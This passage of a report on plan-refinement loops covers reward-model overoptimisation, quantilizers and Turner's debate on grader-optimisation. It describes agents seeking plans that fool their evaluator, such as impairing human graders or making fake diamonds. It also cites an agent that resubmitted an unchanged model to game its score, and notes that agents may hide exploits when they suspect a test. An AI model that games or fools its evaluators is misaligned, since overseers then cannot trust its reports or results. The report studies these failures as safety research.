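A developer can also let the search expose the evaluator's faults and then correct them. If a loop finds an itinerary that looks cheap because one flight has no listed price, someone can mark it as a bad plan and retrain the evaluator before searching again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this cycle for language models trained on human preferences. Each round had four steps:

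1. The current model writes pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts.
2. A large reward model, standing in for people, marks the better answer in each pair.
3. A small reward model learns from these choices.
4. The language model trains to score well with the small reward model.

In the first round, the large model's ratings of the answers eventually collapsed as the language model moved away from its original output. Over the following rounds, the two reward models' ratings moved closer together and the answers improved. For most versions of the method, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

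The two choices that made the biggest difference were training each new evaluator on the preferences from all rounds, rather than only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size, and restarting the language model from its original state each round. Restarting was the most reliable way to avoid carrying flaws over from earlier rounds. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the last trained model, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. For plan refinement, this suggests returning to an early draft after correcting the evaluator, because the latest plan may contain many features that scored well only with the old evaluator.

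This remedy needs accurate new judgements of the outcome value in every round. Wolf and colleagues' stand-in for people was consistent and always available, unlike real reviewers. If reviewers have the same blind spot as the evaluator, retraining will preserve it. The new judgements can't serve as a held-out test once the evaluator has been trained on them. Retraining also doesn't always help, as Agrawal and colleagues found with world models.

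### What restraint gives up

Stopping rules, quantilizers and distance penalties all favour plans close to the starting point, but some of the best plans are far from it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticises an earlier method of restrained selection for passing over better answers that are slightly unusual. The paper proposes a different form of caution, and its results kept improving as the number of candidates grew.

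A quantilizer can give up a lot of value when the evaluator is more reliable than the developer fears. If the example with one defective plan in 1,000 had no defects, the best of 1,000 drafts would be worth 2.29 on average, while a quantilizer with p = 0.05 would still get only 1.46. This quantilizer will choose a plan that turns up once in a million drafts at most 20 times in a million. That limit protects the user from a rare disaster, but it applies equally to a rare breakthrough.

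## Whether an agent should aim at good evaluations of its plans

Stopping rules and quantilizers limit how far a search goes but don't change its goal. In two essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that it is a mistake to give an agent the goal of finding plans that an evaluator rates highly, and that improving the evaluator won't solve the problem. He restated this in December 2022 in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, which calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

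Turner is writing about agents far more capable than those of 2022, and he bases his argument on thought experiments. The best objections appeared in the comments on his essays, where he and several other researchers debated at length.

### The argument

Turner calls the proposer an actor and the evaluator a grader. His main example is an AI that is supposed to make as many diamonds as possible. The actor proposes plans, and the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. Suppose training works perfectly, so that the actor wants exactly what its designers intended it to want, namely high grades. The argument then runs as follows:

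1. The actor wants a high grade. Diamonds matter to it only as a way of getting one.
2. Any realistic grader makes mistakes on some plans, and some of those plans get higher grades than any plan that really makes diamonds.
3. The actor therefore prefers plans that fool the grader, and looks for them.
4. A better grader makes fewer mistakes, but the actor still wants to find the ones that remain.

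The second premise relies on the number of possible plans, which grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10^20 plans of 20 steps. A grader that badly overrates only one plan in a trillion would overrate 100 million of them. A grader a thousand times more reliable would still overrate 100,000, and for 30-step plans it would overrate 10^15.

Turner gives examples of how a plan might fool three quite different graders:

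| How the grader rates a plan | What might fool it |
|---|---|
| Enhanced humans think for 5,000 years about how many diamonds the plan will produce | A sequence of actions that impairs their thinking as they study it, so that they stop early and report a huge number |
| A program simulates the next 100 years and counts the diamonds at the end | Diamonds that exist only around the time of the count, or a plan whose effects the program predicts wrongly |
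| A model measures how strongly the predicted future activates its concept of a diamond | Objects that activate the concept without being diamonds |

The computer scientist Wei Dai said that if he were the human grader in the first row, he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers. If he still couldn't judge a plan safely, he would return an error instead of looking at it. Turner answered that some plan would get through unless the whole procedure was perfectly robust. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident that nobody would do so even if the grader was somewhat smarter than the actor.

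### Two children

Turner's other example is a mother whose son keeps getting into trouble at school. She wants him to take his education seriously, and Turner imagines that she can choose what he cares about. One version of the boy cares about working hard and behaving well, while the other cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be working hard and behaving well, according to his mental model of her.

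At first the two boys behave alike. Then the second boy realizes that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and unconsciously overrates plans that involve being near the teacher. He starts putting a little less effort into his work and spending a little more time with the teacher. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might discover that his model of his mother outputs a rating of 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, for a plan to write strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at a certain angle.

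The first boy has no reason to write the symbols, because writing them isn't hard work. He still makes plans. In one of Turner's scenes, his friends are discussing a video game before class, and he predicts that if he stays he will daydream through mathematics, so he finds an excuse to leave. He chooses this plan because he expects it to help him work, not to get a high rating for it.

### Three uses of an evaluation

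Turner doesn't object to every use of a grader. He distinguishes three cases:

- **An evaluation as a step in planning.** Someone thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun.
- **An evaluation used in training.** Researchers reward an agent whenever it touches a diamond. The rewards change how the agent makes decisions, but it doesn't follow that the agent ends up wanting rewards.
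- **A high evaluation as the motive.** Someone's only goal in life is to find and carry out the plan that he himself would rate as the most fun. He would happily accept a plan that tricked him into overrating it.

Only the last is grader-optimisation. Turner clarified in December 2022, after some confusion, that the term applies when the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor is optimising. The grader doesn't need to exist physically. The actor could optimise for the rating that Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while, so the argument doesn't depend on the actor tampering with a machine.

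An ordinary refinement loop formally fits the first case, since scoring is one of its steps. But the person with five ideas can drop the most promising one if something about it bothers him, whereas the loop only checks whether `new > best`. It keeps a higher-scoring revision whether the proposer aimed for a better plan, aimed for a higher score or, like a fixed set of rewriting rules, had no aim. In the earlier example of a project plan that fills up with review meetings, the proposer added meetings at random, and the acceptance rule alone was enough to produce the useless plan.

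A loop can therefore produce the results of grader-optimisation without containing a grader-optimiser. Turner separately criticises the most extreme form of this selection, "argmax", which means rating every possible plan and choosing the highest-rated. He considers it hopeless whatever the agent's motives, because it is certain to encounter the grader's worst mistakes. A refinement loop tries only a tiny fraction of the possible plans, so it faces a weaker version of this problem.

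### Values can be wrong too

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that an agent might trick its evaluator but asked what the alternative was. Somebody has to give the first boy his values, and that can also go wrong. The mother might raise a son who values difficult tasks that require hard work, so he enrols in increasingly hard courses and his grades keep falling.

Turner replied that values don't have to be exactly right. People love their mothers even though there is no precisely correct way to do so. A person with a strange extra value that took control only when he saw a particular QR code would probably live much the same life. On this view, values direct the search for plans, whereas the search works against a grader, so a single plan that the grader badly overrates is enough to ruin the result.

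Shah agreed that an agent's values need not be perfect but said that other kinds of error would matter. For example, the trainers might mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds and reward the agent for producing them. Or they might reward it for making pretty, transparent rocks, which at the time happen to be diamonds, and the agent may later fill the universe with clear quartz. Shah also argued that a grader can be imperfect, as long as the particular actor it grades can't exploit its mistakes.

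Adam Shimi suggested in the same thread that grader-optimisation adds a difficulty. Designers must instil the intended goal in either case, but with a grader they must also handle the gap between a good evaluation and a good outcome. Shah doubted that the second difficulty adds much, because he expected methods that solve one to solve the other. He also saw an advantage in using a grader, because its evaluations can change after training. If its owner isn't sure whether he prefers diamonds or sapphires, the grader can give the highest grade to a plan that helps him find out.

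Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, thought Turner's comparison left out the programmer. A programmer who wants diamonds can build an agent that pursues them as the agent understands them, or one that pursues them as a grader understands them. If either understanding differs from the programmer's, the agent may find a plan that looks like an exploit to the programmer and a brilliant idea to the agent. The conflict is easier to overlook in the first case because it is between the agent and the programmer rather than between two parts of the machine.

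The two sides also make different assumptions about what has gone right. Charles Foster, who defended Turner's position, pointed out that a grader-optimiser wants to manipulate the grader even when everything goes according to plan. Shah replied that the grader would then be perfect, so there would be nothing to manipulate. Foster had assumed only that the agent got its intended motive. That is enough to guarantee an agent that wants diamonds, but a grader-optimiser with its intended motive could still exploit the grader's mistakes. The comparison favours Turner's alternative only if instilling a good enough value is easier than building a good enough grader, and nobody in the discussion had evidence on that.

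### Two or three plans

People usually consider only a few plans before they act. Turner said that he rarely considers more than three, and that most of his planning happens earlier, in the habits of thought that bring those three to mind. Shah objected that considering only a few plans isn't safe in itself, because safety depends on how the agent came up with them. They might all resemble plans that have worked before, which would help for a while, but people will eventually want new kinds of plan. If the agent hasn't selected its plans strongly for anything, it probably isn't very capable.

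A calculation supports Shah's objection. Suppose a plan that exploits the grader always scores higher than one that doesn't, and each draft independently has the same chance of containing an exploit. The table shows the probability that the highest-scoring draft contains an exploit.

| Chance of an exploit per draft | 3 drafts | 1,000 drafts | 1,000,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million (the proposer isn't looking for exploits) | 0.0003% | 0.1% | 63% |
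| One in five (the proposer is looking for them) | 49% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The risk of choosing an overfitted plan depends on both the proposer's motive and the amount of search. Choosing among three drafts is safe only if the proposer isn't looking for exploits, meaning plans that score well because of flaws in the evaluation. Even if it isn't, a wide enough search will find them.

Dai raised this second problem, arguing that an agent that ignores dangerous parts of the space of plans still picks the best of what is left, and may find a plan that fools it. He said people are regularly fooled this way, when they fall for scams or invent crazy ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and so have as many chances of going wrong. Turner agreed that people fall for such ideas and said that Dai had raised his estimate of how common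 dangerous thoughts are. But he maintained that a sensible agent tries to avoid them, while a grader-optimiser tries to find them.

Another commenter, tailcalled, described how the first boy could come to harm. He reads some popular neuroscience, decides that brain surgery would make him more hard-working and asks a friend to operate. Turner accepted that this could happen. The boy has overrated the plan without looking for one to overrate. A good motive makes such a mistake less likely but no less harmful, since the surgery would still kill him.

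Dai also compared the problem to charitable funding. Funders receive many proposals, some written to exploit their judgement, and they respond by improving their checks, and nobody considers the task hopeless. Turner replied that funders have to deal with manipulative applicants because such people already exist, but that an engineer designing a system from scratch shouldn't add any.

Shah later questioned whether the distinction was clear. Turner had written pseudocode for an agent that values diamonds, and it included a loop that sampled changes to a plan. As far as Shah could see, the only purpose of this step was to find changes whose predicted consequences would score highly on the agent's own diamond evaluation, so Shah asked why it didn't count as grader-optimisation. Turner admitted that he was still "somewhat confused" about the exact definition and had relied on examples for that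 reason. His pseudocode is similar to the refinement loops in this report, so the distinction is least clear in the case most relevant here.

### Agents that think about their own evaluator

An agent that understands how it chooses plans might be able to avoid choosing ones it overrates. Foster observed that an argmax agent considers what would happen if it carried out a given plan, but not what would happen if it used a given method to choose plans. If it also considered the method, it would predict that rating every possible plan leads it to choose one it overrates, and it would search differently. Turner likewise expected intelligent agents to limit the optimizer's curse, because overrated plans bring them less of what they want.

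Shah thought that this applied equally to both kinds of agent. Suppose an AI that values diamonds finds a way to make them with 0.001% less energy but slightly more impurities. It has to decide whether the result still counts as a diamond, so its search for efficiency is in effect also a search for weak points in its concept of a diamond. A man who only wants to believe that he owns diamonds is careful about his goal too. Before putting electrodes in his brain, he might study neuroscience to make sure that the person who feels satisfied afterwards will still be him.

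Foster's answer depends on what the agent counts as a mistake. An agent that wants diamonds is worse off if it wrongly predicts how many it will get, so thinking about its evaluator helps it avoid that error. But if the agent wants a high predicted number, the same error benefits it, and thinking about the evaluator helps it find more of them. Reflection therefore protects the user only from errors that the agent also regards as errors. Foster withdrew his earlier claim that a grader-optimiser always works against its own interests, because an agent whose only standard is the grade has no reason to consider the grade wrong.

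### Which premises hold up

The first premise is true by definition, but the third needs a qualification. An agent that wants a high grade prefers dishonest plans only if they get higher grades than honest plans or are easier to find. If many honest plans already get the maximum grade, the agent has little reason to look for dishonest ones.

The second premise is convincing for open-ended plans, but it isn't true of every grader. Turner conceded that a grader that gives 1 to a single specified plan and 0 to all others can't be fooled. His narrower claim is that nobody knows how to make an argmax agent find a real-world plan that does what people wanted and that they couldn't have specified themselves. A validator such as VAL is close to a counterexample because it can check long plans that nobody wrote by hand, but Turner's claim is about the world outside any formal description. He also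 expected few problems when an agent chooses from a small set of actions, but serious problems when an action can be three paragraphs of English. Research plans and itineraries belong to the second group.

The fourth premise holds for the actor's motive, since a better grader doesn't stop the actor from wanting to fool it. But the actor may not succeed. An exploit somewhere among 10^20 plans does no harm if the actor can't find it, and in the experiments with reward models, larger evaluators withstood more search pressure. Turner's pessimism depends on a prediction that future actors will be capable enough to understand the grader in detail.

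Turner's claim that robust grading is unnecessary is the weakest part of his case, because it assumes that someone can instil good values in the agent instead. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, wrote that if planning is too useful to give up, somebody will have to find a safe way to get its benefits. Turner said he wasn't against planning but had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks.

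For someone running a refinement loop today, the claim about selection matters more, and it doesn't depend on the proposer's motives. Replacing a proposer that aims at high scores with one that aims at good plans would move the loop to the upper row of the table above, but the acceptance rule would still keep any overrated plan that the proposer wrote by accident.

### An observation that would tell the motives apart

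Shah asked for an example of a grader-optimiser failing that he couldn't match with an equivalent failure by an agent with its own values. He wanted it described in terms of results, without words like "trying" or "caring". Foster proposed a testable meaning for those words, in which an agent cares about whatever its decisions depend on. In the video game CoinRun, an agent that has learned to go to the coin and one that has learned to go to the right-hand end of the level behave identically as long as the coin is there. If someone moves the coin, they go to different places.

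To apply this to plans, a developer needs a case where the agent knows that a better score can mean a worse outcome. The earlier budget check that counts unpriced flights as free would work. The developer states clearly that the traveller needs a trip within budget, warns the agent about the fault in half of the runs, and compares how often its drafts include unpriced flights with and without that warning.

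| What the agent wants | Effect of learning about the fault |
|---|---|
| A good trip | Fewer unpriced flights, or a report that the evaluator is wrong |
| A high score | More unpriced flights |

The developer has to count the unpriced flights in all the drafts, including those the loop rejects. The accepted plans would contain too many in either case, because the acceptance rule favours plans with unpriced flights. A low count isn't conclusive, since an agent that suspects it is being tested may avoid the exploit for that reason.

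Some of the behaviour described earlier comes close to this test. The agent that resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance, knew that the model hadn't improved, so at that moment it was pursuing the score. The agent that added a testimonial to a web page and lost sign-ups seems to have believed that testimonials work, which is an ordinary mistake.

The developer could also use the result to decide how to handle known faults in the evaluator. Describing a fault in the prompt is an easy partial remedy if the agent aims for a good trip. But if it aims for a high score, the description shows it what to exploit, so the developer should fix the evaluator first.
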